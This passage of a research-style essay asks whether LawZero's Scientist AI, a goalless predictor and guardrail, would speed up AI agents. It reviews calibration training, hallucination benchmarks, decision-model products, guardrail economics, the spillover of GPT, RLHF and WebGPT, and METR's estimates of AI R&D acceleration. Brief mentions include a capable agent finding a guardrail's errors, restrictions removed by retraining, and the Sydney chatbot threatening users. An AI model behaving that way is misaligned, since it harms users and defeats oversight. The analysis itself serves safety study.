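A logarithmic penalty would not work in place of the squared one, although it is also a proper scoring rule. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while deliberate nonsense given with zero confidence would earn 0. The Scientist AI's Predictor could not avoid a penalty this way, because it has to judge the statement in the query. An agent chooses its own answers, so it also needs a reward for being right.

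Rewarding a model for calibration with this formula also rewards it for deciding well when to act. Suppose an agent acts on an answer only if q is above a threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its net gain is exactly half of the reward above. In the database example, t is 0.98, since skipping the check saves $200 if the copy is complete and loses $9,800 if it is not. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same formula, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100, to rank models that make decisions for software.

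Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts, and removed some of the supporting paragraphs so the model could not always know the answer. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on math and had them state how confident they were in their reasoning, with a penalty for confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The table compares each method with ordinary training on right and wrong answers.

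| Experiment | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, calibration training | Calibration error, ordinary training | Calibration error, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same model, other subjects | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3 model, math | 66.6% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Same model, other subjects | 47.2% | 51.6% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
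| Lee and Lee, Llama model, math | 59.5% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Same model, other subjects | 40.5% | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Calibration improved in every row. Accuracy fell slightly on the kind of question used in training. On other subjects, it was higher than after ordinary training, partly because ordinary training had lowered accuracy there from its starting level of 51.4% for the Qwen3 model and 46.0% for the Llama model. In another experiment by Damani and colleagues, with a model trained on math, the calibration reward lowered accuracy on other subjects from 52.5% to 50.9%. These methods make models much better at recognizing when they may be wrong, but they don't reliably raise accuracy.

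Stated confidence can still raise accuracy indirectly. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, so that one answer at 90% could outvote two matching answers at 20% each. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

Agent builders can adopt these methods easily. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a model that picks an option a with probability pₐ and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option was right. The average training step is then:

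Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

As *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains, this is ordinary reinforcement learning that lowers the Brier score, so a developer only has to change the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide for agent developers, already teaches Damani and colleagues' reward as a drop-in replacement for the usual one. Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues found that this gave a calibration error of 0.07 on familiar questions, nearly as good as the 0.03 from retraining, but required two large models.

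### Confidence during long tasks

Researchers have also used confidence to decide how much computing to use on a problem. *CoRefine* (2026) tracks how concentrated a model's next-word probabilities are as it reasons. High confidence early on was misleading, and overall confidence was not a reliable sign of a correct answer, but drops and trends in confidence were useful for deciding whether to keep refining the answer. The controller in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) estimates the chance of success from trusting the current result, falling back, or expanding the search, then subtracts a penalty for the extra computing.

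Calibration is harder for agents because their errors accumulate, as they do in long simulations. An agent that reports only its confidence in the last step will be badly overconfident about the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to be useful, which is true if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting data. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore estimates confidence from signals across the agent's whole sequence of steps.

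Agent researchers wanted calibrated confidence for their own reasons and developed it by adapting their existing models. None of this work needed a non-agentic predictor.

### Calibration and general capability

If better calibration always came with greater capability, research on calibration would be hard to separate from research on making AI more powerful. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, as part of a study of which safety benchmarks measure something distinct from capability and which mostly rise with it. They compared language models' calibration scores with their accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and made a similar comparison for image classifiers.

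The correlation with accuracy depended on the measure. Among chat models, it was 95.5% for the Brier score, with the scale reversed so that higher meant better, but only 20.1% for a version of calibration error. The results for image classifiers were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. By comparison, different capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

The Brier score's two terms, calibration and refinement, explain the difference. Refinement improves as a model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it dominates when researchers compare models of very different ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that the Brier score is a misleading measure of safety progress across models, and recommended calibration error instead.

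These are correlations among models from 2024 or earlier, and they do not show what happens when a developer tries to improve calibration. The later training experiments provide some evidence on this, since they greatly reduced calibration error but barely changed accuracy.

This evidence partly counters the concern that calibration research accelerates agent development, but it is less reassuring about LawZero's work. The uninformative predictor in the first table has no calibration error but would be useless as a guardrail, because it would give harmful and harmless actions the same probability. A guardrail also needs good refinement, which, unlike calibration, improves with capability. LawZero presents this as an advantage, arguing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. If so, whatever makes the Predictor safer will usually make it a better component for an agent too.

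### Leading models still guess

Agents have become very capable despite poor calibration. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra still ranked second on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model capability. It also led two tests of agents, one on scientific research tasks and one on planning and acting in the real world.

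Models that guess less are not consistently more or less capable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the knowledge test, 4%, but scored 50 on the overall index in October, eight points below the leader. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and scored 60, close behind Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the knowledge questions correctly, the highest figure in the ranking, and had a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which implies a hallucination rate of around 70%.

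Companies have also reached similar scores on this test in different ways. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, Anthropic's model scored highest because it guessed less often, while OpenAI's and xAI's models scored well mainly because they answered more questions correctly.

The hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of calibration. A model might estimate its chances of being right well and answer anyway, because most tests give no credit for declining. Avoiding hallucination counts for only 5% of Artificial Analysis's overall index. These rankings therefore show that agents can do well on benchmarks while guessing a lot, but not that guessing would be harmless in a job where mistakes have serious consequences.

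OpenAI also reduced guessing sharply with a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose modestly. OpenAI did not need LawZero's methods to do this, although 51% is still far from reliable.

### Calibrated predictions as a product

Diogo Almeida, who worked on the research behind ChatGPT and founded TypeSafe, argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that poor calibration holds back automation, because a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate it unless it indicates which cases belong to the other 5%. Almeida has a product to sell, but a simple example supports the argument. If an agent processes 1,000 invoices and makes 50 mistakes, a person has to review all 1,000 to find them. If an equally accurate agent flags 80 uncertain cases that include 45 of the mistakes, the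 person reviews only those 80, which reduces the reviewing by more than 90% but lets five mistakes through.

TypeSafe released its model, Jev, in September 2026. Jev picks from answers that a developer has defined in advance, rather than writing text, and attaches a probability to each answer. TypeSafe trained it with reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. About three weeks later, OpenAI released a service that Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, calls very similar. When Willison gave the OpenAI service a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0.

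Agents already use such models. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists choosing an agent's next action as one use of the API. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Datadog who uses the API to score the risk of commands that agents generate. Smith's *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft sells a competing model for verification and workflow control. Saha's *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026) mentions other models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare.

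A developer can therefore already buy a system that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, which is what LawZero's Predictor is supposed to do. The companies selling these systems train them differently from the Predictor and offer no safety argument about hidden goals. But several companies released similar models quickly, which suggests that agent builders would not have waited for LawZero to supply the basic idea.

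Agents' probabilities are not very reliable yet. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort messages into 77 categories. When Jev gave an answer a probability of 100%, it was right 97.5% of the time, but answers with probabilities of 60% to 70% were right only 44% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities with 50 labeled examples cut the error by a third.

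*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that no model like Jev can be calibrated for everyone. Two companies might define spam the same way but receive different mail, so that a certain kind of message is spam 70% of the time at one and 40% at the other. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same message and instructions. A predictor given enough information about each company could in principle give them different probabilities. Without that information, each company can recalibrate the predictions using its own records.

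Recalibration needs past cases, though, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation has few or none. In the training experiments, calibration errors on unfamiliar subjects were still 0.17 to 0.21 after calibration training. LawZero could contribute most in unfamiliar situations, if learning causal mechanisms keeps its probabilities calibrated there. An agent that could detect when a task was beyond its abilities could work alone for longer, because it would stop and ask at the right moments.

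### Guardrails and the demand for agents

A guardrail can increase the use of agents even if agent builders copy nothing from it. In the conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio names the commercial value of automating human work as one reason for agents' rapid progress. A trustworthy guardrail would let companies capture more of that value.

If a company would earn $5 from each task an agent completes, but one task in 200 involves a harmful action that costs $2,000, the expected loss is $10 a task and the company does not use the agent. A guardrail that blocks 90% of harmful actions, and mistakenly blocks 2% of harmless ones, reduces the expected loss to $1 a task and the earnings to about $4.90. The company now has a reason to deploy the agent. Over a million tasks, 500 harmful actions would get through, compared with none when the agent was not in use.

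The usual reply to the objection is that companies are already deploying agents, so a guardrail mostly reduces existing risks. For example, a competitor that earns $15 a task would have used the agent even without the guardrail, so the guardrail reduces its harmful actions from 5,000 to 500 per million tasks.

Whether a guardrail reduces total harm depends on how much use of agents grows. If it blocks a share b of harmful actions, total harm falls as long as the number of tasks grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − b). Use would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit if b is 90%, but only double if b is 50%.

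The reply is therefore convincing for programming and office work, where agents are already common and a guardrail alone is unlikely to increase their use tenfold. It is weaker in fields such as running industrial equipment, where the risk of an accident or a lawsuit keeps agents out almost entirely, so nearly all deployment that followed a guardrail would be new. Governments could require guardrails for agents already in use, which would reduce harm whether or not companies find the guardrails profitable.

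Even where total harm falls, the guardrail can speed up agent development. Safer agents bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on building more capable ones. The tenfold threshold holds only if the guardrail catches the same share of harmful actions however capable the agents become. If Bengio is right that a capable enough agent can find a guardrail's errors, b could be much lower than estimated from tests on ordinary mistakes, and companies would by then have deployed more agents because of those tests.

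## What earlier predictive and safety research gave agent builders

It is too early to know what agent builders will do with LawZero's predictor or guardrail, but older research has had years to spread. Language-model pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and WebGPT, a project on factual accuracy, all helped to produce the general-purpose agents that companies now sell, though none began as an attempt to build them. It is much harder to establish whether this research made the agents arrive sooner.

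### Predicting text

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a large body of text. OpenAI used it in 2018 for the first GPT model, hoping to improve results on tasks such as answering questions about a passage. In the interview with Bengio, Wiblin compared the Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. The comparison also fits GPT, because nothing in its training favored one outcome in the world over another, and it could only output text.

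GPT-2 followed in 2019 and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. By the end of 2021, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to act by using a text-based web browser (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). GPT-3 could not do this at first because it did not know the browser's commands, but it learned them from about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. The harder skills, such as understanding a web page and writing an answer based on it, came from pretraining.

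The next step made the models easier to direct. A pretrained model continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if completing a list. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which has the same architecture as GPT-3 but was trained further on human data to follow written instructions.

Scaffolds came into wide use about a year later. In March 2023, Willison pointed out how easy it was to run a language model in a loop with tools such as a Wikipedia search. By 2025, Moonshot AI was also training its reasoning and agentic models with reinforcement learning.

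It therefore took three and a half years to get from the first GPT to a browsing agent, and about seven to reach models trained for agentic work by large-scale reinforcement learning. At each stage, developers kept the predictor and added something much smaller. This is the best historical evidence for the objection's claim about transfer, because a system with no goals of its own became the main component of agents.

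GPT is weaker evidence about safety research, because OpenAI did not develop it as a safer alternative to agents and nothing stopped its developers from turning it into an agent. Others were also close behind. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design GPT uses, in 2017, and Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, came out the same year as GPT.

### Learning from human preferences

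Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a stronger connection to safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. A network learned to predict their choices, and the agent then trained with those predictions as its reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and they could teach it complex new behaviors in about an hour of their time.

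Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a method for agents from the start. It was first used to train agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and it was meant to let people give an agent goals that are too complicated to write down as a formula.

Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that RLHF was also meant as a foundation for more ambitious safety techniques, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. These techniques all require a model to learn from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to considered this impractical.

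Applying RLHF to language took longer than planned. A prototype in mid-2017 looked too weak to be worth scaling because the language models of the time were poor. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first project with language models in 2019. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and ChatGPT in November of that year, almost five and a half years after the original RLHF paper.

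### The dispute over Christiano's assessment

ChatGPT's success led some people in AI safety to ask whether RLHF had done more harm than good. Christiano thought RLHF had only a small effect on the pace of AI. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of three years is about three days).

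He gave several reasons. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so companies could have managed without it for a while. As models became more valuable, somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. Holding back RLHF would have left people unaware of how capable the models already were, and progress would have jumped when they found out.

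A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of additional investment in AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic added that Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI, was the only other company to set up its own RLHF training in the year and a half between the two models.

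The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was actually about two and a half years, which helps the critic's case. But the claim about other companies leaves out DeepMind, which trained a model, GopherCite, on human preferences and published it in March 2022. GopherCite doesn't settle the matter either, because Irving, who co-wrote the GopherCite paper, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. The same small group of people had brought RLHF to all three companies, so nobody can tell how soon one of the companies would have developed it independently.

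The dispute is partly about how much RLHF improves on imitation. OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and had trained only the later one with reinforcement learning. Christiano called the difference between them real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the models may have had different pretraining data. The earlier model had also learned from outputs that people rated highly, so the comparison was largely between two ways of using human feedback.

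The WebGPT experiments provide a cleaner comparison. People preferred the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time over those of a model trained only to imitate people, where 50% would mean no difference. Nakano and colleagues also had the imitating model write 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences rated highest. People preferred these selected answers to the imitating model's ordinary ones 68% of the time. Human feedback helped, but reinforcement learning was not the best way to use it, at least on this task. This supports Christiano's view that companies had workable alternatives.

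Average quality may be the wrong measure for a commercial product, though, since one offensive reply can do a company a lot of damage. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that threatened and insulted some users. The critic cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Without details of its training, Sydney is weak evidence for either side.

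Christiano attributed most of the excitement about ChatGPT not to RLHF but to the product being free and easy to use, and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT brought the public reaction forward by no more than that. But OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too, so the timing does not show how people would have reacted without the method.

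By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano agreed this was plausible. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly on the grounds that the new money would go more directly into building general AI. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least 4 to 8 of those weeks.

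All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano's "few days" covers only his own contribution. Still, even a critic who considered RLHF seriously harmful put the effect at months rather than years. The critic also worried about harms that a time estimate does not measure, such as large companies joining a race and making AI harder to regulate.

### Whether small gains add up

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the argument that others would have done the work anyway, because useful ideas can go unnoticed for a long time when few people are looking for them. For example, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew that language models do better when told to reason step by step. The idea took a few years to become widely known, and companies then began training models to do it.

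The post also argues that small gains compound, so a slight push now could bring a catastrophe much closer. A commenter replied that this is false if capability grows exponentially. Suppose that capability doubles every year and a new method adds 1% to it. The field is then about five days ahead of where it would have been:

ln(1.01) / ln(2) ≈ 0.014 years

Ten years later, it is still five days ahead. The extra capability has grown, but the time gained has not.

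The post could be right if growth is faster than exponential. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, a 1% increase in capability removes about 1% of the time left. That is more than a month if powerful AI is ten years away, but less than four days if it is one year away. Under this kind of growth, safety research speeds up AI development more if it spills over early than if it spills over late.

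Another commenter argued to Christiano that working on RLHF either did nothing for safety, because others would have developed it anyway, or sped up dangerous AI, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or in a different way can matter a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. LawZero faces a similar dilemma. The more confident it is that companies would soon have found its methods, the less credit it can take for discovering them, although it could still deserve credit for combining them into a safer system.

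### Products and larger models

RLHF could also have sped up AI by making models easier to sell, though the debate so far has been about whether it made them better. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that RLHF played a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch because it made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which often said offensive things. That made ChatGPT acceptable to users, the media and governments. Nielsen expects later alignment techniques to have the same effect. LawZero's guardrail would fit this pattern well.

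RLHF may also have encouraged OpenAI to build larger models. Dario Amodei, who started the safety team where much of this work took place, later told fellow founders of Anthropic that the models were scaled up because they had been too weak for RLHF. Another founder added that the team wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take safety seriously.

If so, comparing ChatGPT with a version without RLHF misses much of the effect, because both versions would depend on a large model that OpenAI built partly for safety research. Christiano himself thought the case for harm was stronger for safety-minded people's involvement in training language models than for RLHF. But a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that Alec Radford had introduced pretraining at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment.

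LawZero could also accelerate development in this way if it or its partners train a model as large as the leading ones mainly to prove that the model is safe.

### WebGPT

WebGPT is the closest of these cases to LawZero's work, because its purpose was to make a model's answers more accurate. Hilton explains in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that the project was an early step toward models that rarely state falsehoods they could have avoided. The model quoted web pages to support its answers so that people could check them without doing their own research.

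The model found those quotes by issuing commands, up to 100 per question. At each step, it received a summary of the question, the current page and its earlier actions, and could then run a search, follow a link, scroll, save a quote or stop browsing. The summary was its only memory between steps. This setup is much like the scaffold a developer would need for the stateless Scientist AI, except that here the model itself picked the actions.

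People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative, since a model can avoid falsehoods by giving uninformative answers.

OpenAI put the idea into a product 15 months later, when *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a web browser for ChatGPT and listed WebGPT first among the projects that had motivated it. Several WebGPT authors, including Hilton, worked on the launch. Such tools took longer to become dependable. Willison wrote in April 2025 that AI search-based research "actually works now", more than two years after the first glimpses of it in products from Perplexity and Microsoft.

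Critics had worried that WebGPT would encourage more research on agents that interact with the outside world. Hilton took the concern seriously but considered the case for it weak, partly because he thought only very tight restrictions on access would make a capable model much safer. He still suggested thinking carefully before training models on tasks with real-world side effects. OpenAI's new browser limited such effects because it could read pages but not submit forms. But there was now a market for models that act for users, and other plugins in the same launch let ChatGPT do so through companies such as Instacart and Expedia.

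Even so, WebGPT may not have made browsing agents arrive much sooner. OpenAI also credited GopherCite, Facebook's BlenderBot 2 and Google's LaMDA 2. Facebook had published its work on searching the internet about half a year before WebGPT. Its system could only write search queries and read the results. WebGPT could also move from page to page, but this was a fairly small further step.

LawZero could repeat this history on a small scale. If it trains a component to choose which documents the Scientist AI looks up, it would be training a research skill, and agent builders could use the same training method to make their agents better at research.

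### How far the precedents apply to LawZero

LawZero's case is unusual because the Scientist AI is meant to be a predictor without goals and is being developed for safety. None of the precedents here combines these two features. GPT was a predictor without goals, but OpenAI did not create it for safety. People concerned about safety developed RLHF and WebGPT, both of which involved training models to act. The history therefore supports two separate claims, that goalless predictors make good foundations for agents and that safety research can end up in commercial products. Combining them into a forecast about the Scientist AI takes some guesswork.

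LawZero is also further from the companies that would use its results. The people behind RLHF and WebGPT worked at OpenAI, so they could help turn their research into products, and some took their expertise to DeepMind and Anthropic. This distance should slow adoption of LawZero's work, though less so if it works with companies like Cohere or if its researchers leave for bigger laboratories.

Another difference is that nobody designed GPT-3 to resist being turned into an agent, while LawZero plans to restrict what users can ask its system. But a company with its own copy of the system could get around these restrictions by training it further. This might not take much training, since 6,000 demonstrations were enough to teach GPT-3 to use a browser.

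These cases also make spillover look more common than it is, because they are well known for having spilled over. Christiano recalled that most of the follow-up research to RLHF did not work well with GPT-3, and that he had expected debate and similar techniques to succeed with models about a hundred times smaller than those the techniques turned out to need. A fairer estimate would start with all the safety research from a given year, such as 2017, and count how much of it agent builders use now.

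The dates also show only how long companies took to adopt a method, not how long they would have taken to find it themselves. RLHF appeared in 2017 and reached a mass-market product in 2022. The published record doesn't establish when OpenAI's product teams would have invented it without the safety researchers. If they would have done so in 2021 and needed a year to put it to use, ChatGPT would have come out at about the same time. If they would have needed until 2024, the safety researchers may have brought ChatGPT forward by two or three years.

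## How much sooner agents would arrive

People in the dispute over RLHF gave estimates ranging from a few days to a few months, all of them guesses. Any estimate for LawZero's research will also be a guess, but splitting it into parts makes it easier to see where people disagree.

### A simple estimate

The expected time gained is roughly:

chance the research succeeds × chance of adoption × months by which the method arrives early × fractional increase in the pace of agent progress during those months

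These factors quantify the first four conditions of the objection. The method arrives early if agent builders have it before they would have found it themselves. The table shows two cases with invented inputs, one chosen by someone who expects little acceleration and one by someone who expects a lot.

| | Success | Adoption | Months early | Increase in pace | Expected time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
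| Small effect | 0.3 | 0.5 | 18 | 5% | 0.135 months, or about four days |
| Large effect | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36 | 30% | 4.86 months |

Both results are averages over very different outcomes. In the first case, there is a 15% chance that agents arrive 27 days sooner and an 85% chance that nothing changes. In the second, there is a 45% chance that they arrive almost 11 months sooner.

The second result is 36 times the first. The increase in pace accounts for a factor of six, and the other three inputs together account for another factor of six. People who disagree about acceleration therefore disagree mostly about how much the method would improve agents, and then about how long companies would have gone without it. The chance of success matters less for deciding whether the research is worthwhile, because a method that fails brings neither the harm nor most of the benefit.

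The inputs in the second case are also unlikely to both be true. Many companies would want to find a method that speeds up agent progress by 30%, so they would probably find it in less than three years. It could still take that long if the method looked unpromising until someone had put a lot of work into it.

The formula is also too simple because it treats the method as something that keeps raising the pace of progress, as a new line of research might, whereas many improvements give only a one-time gain. If the effective computing power behind leading models (hardware combined with the efficiency of the methods) grows tenfold a year, a method that makes training 50% more efficient is worth about two months of progress. That lead disappears once rivals would have found the same method anyway, apart from the effects of whatever people did with the better agents in the meantime.

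A 36-month head start saves much less time if the capability is only a year away. At a 30% faster pace, 12 months of progress take a little over nine, so the gain is less than three months instead of 11. The expected gain in the second case falls from almost five months to just over five weeks.

The formula also doesn't account for who adopts the method. A company that is two years behind could use it to catch up without making the most capable agents arrive any sooner, although more companies would then have dangerous systems. The formula leaves out feedback as well, and a small early gain can grow if better agents speed up AI research.

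### Budgets and parallel work

LawZero has far less money than the companies it hopes to influence. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that the leading companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and training runs. Bengio expected LawZero's funding to reach the hundreds of millions soon, but called even that "peanuts" compared with what the companies have. In an open letter to those companies' employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he mentions a plan to add billions of dollars to the Canadian and German funding.

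These figures are too rough for a precise comparison, and most of the companies' spending is not research. Suppose, for illustration, that LawZero spends $50 million a year and the companies spend $300 billion, a tenth of it on research and experiments. LawZero's budget is then one six-hundredth of their research spending. If progress were proportional to research spending, and everything LawZero did were useful to agents, three years of its work would make agents arrive about two days sooner. NVIDIA's donation of computing resources would add to this, but LawZero did not announce its size.

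The companies also have other sources for much of what LawZero could offer them. By January 2025, Moonshot AI had a loss function of the same form as the GFlowNet loss. Alibaba's Qwen team trains world models for agents, and OpenAI sells calibrated predictions. This parallel work reduces how many months sooner LawZero's versions could arrive, perhaps to zero for some of them.

Agents are improving quickly without the Scientist AI. In a November 2026 update, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The faster the field moves, the less time a given improvement saves. If a method gives agents what used to be a month's progress, and the field now moves twice as fast, the method saves about two weeks.

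### Why a cheap idea could still matter

Comparing budgets is misleading if a few ideas account for much of the progress in AI. Companies spend most of their money on applying methods at scale, and developing a new training principle can cost very little. Bengio worked out the mathematics behind the 2026 Predictor in about eight months. If it led to a better way of training large models, its value to a company would depend on how much computing power the company applied it to, not on how much LawZero had spent.

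The design would also be fairly easy to try. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a developer could keep the neural network architecture, optimization method and raw data that companies use now, and change only the training objective and how the data is presented. He expected training to cost about the same as it does today, and he thought the work would take less than a decade because the design is so close to current ones.

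So far, the claim that little would have to change comes from the designers. It is a selling point for LawZero, but it would also mean that companies could keep what they have already built. The missing algorithm for contextualization is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, and relabeling an internet's worth of text could be expensive or damage performance.

Bengio's reputation makes companies more likely to look at his method. Wiblin introduced him as the most cited living scientist in any field. Bengio thinks companies are shorter on attention for new approaches than on money, and a famous advocate can attract attention.

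LawZero plans to build a proof of concept with hundreds of millions of dollars and use the results to persuade companies to spend the billions that a full-scale model would need. Wiblin encouraged Bengio to release a rough version soon, citing the first GPT as an example. He said it was "complete rubbish" but showed what was possible and drew many people into the industry. That precedent is uncomfortable for anyone worried about acceleration, because if a small Scientist AI beat ordinary models of the same size, agent builders would learn which of many untested ideas was worth scaling up.

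At least one leading company, Anthropic, thinks information can speed up its rivals. When METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). LawZero has been publishing its ideas openly, but Anthropic's secrets presumably concern what already works in very large models, which is more useful to a competitor than a theory nobody has tested at that scale.

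### What automated research changes

The same assessment suggests that AI is changing how fast companies can test ideas, which matters for the estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

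The true figure could be much lower. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument is hard to maintain given the internal models. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

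If METR cannot tell 1.1 from 2.9 with months of access to a company's internal data, nobody will detect a 5% change caused by a few outside papers from LawZero.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labor, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

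1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labor times compute. Tripling it without more compute therefore takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times.
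3. Easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor still. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's guess. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

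Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has argued on the forum LessWrong that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a bottleneck. For example, if coding takes half of an engineer's time and every piece of code needs as much other work as before, even instant coding would only double output. Eight times as much code therefore suggests that engineers now write code for things that were not worth the trouble before, such as testing less promising ideas. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

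Even a smaller gain would make LawZero's method easier to try. Suppose adapting a training run to a new objective used to take five engineers four weeks, or 20 engineer-weeks. With a tenfold speed-up, it takes two engineer-weeks. A manager who would not have given up a whole team for a month might agree to that, so automation weakens the barrier Bengio described, which is a lack of attention.

But the experiments still need computing power, which AI does not make cheaper in the same way. If a company's own AI systems suggest hundreds of ideas a week, more ideas compete for the same processors, and LawZero's method would have to look better than those to be tested.

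Automation should also help companies find the method without LawZero. If they would have needed 36 months at the old pace, and research on methods goes three times as fast, they need only 12. The expected gain in the large-effect case then falls from almost five months to about seven weeks:

0.5 × 0.9 × 12 × 0.3 = 1.62 months

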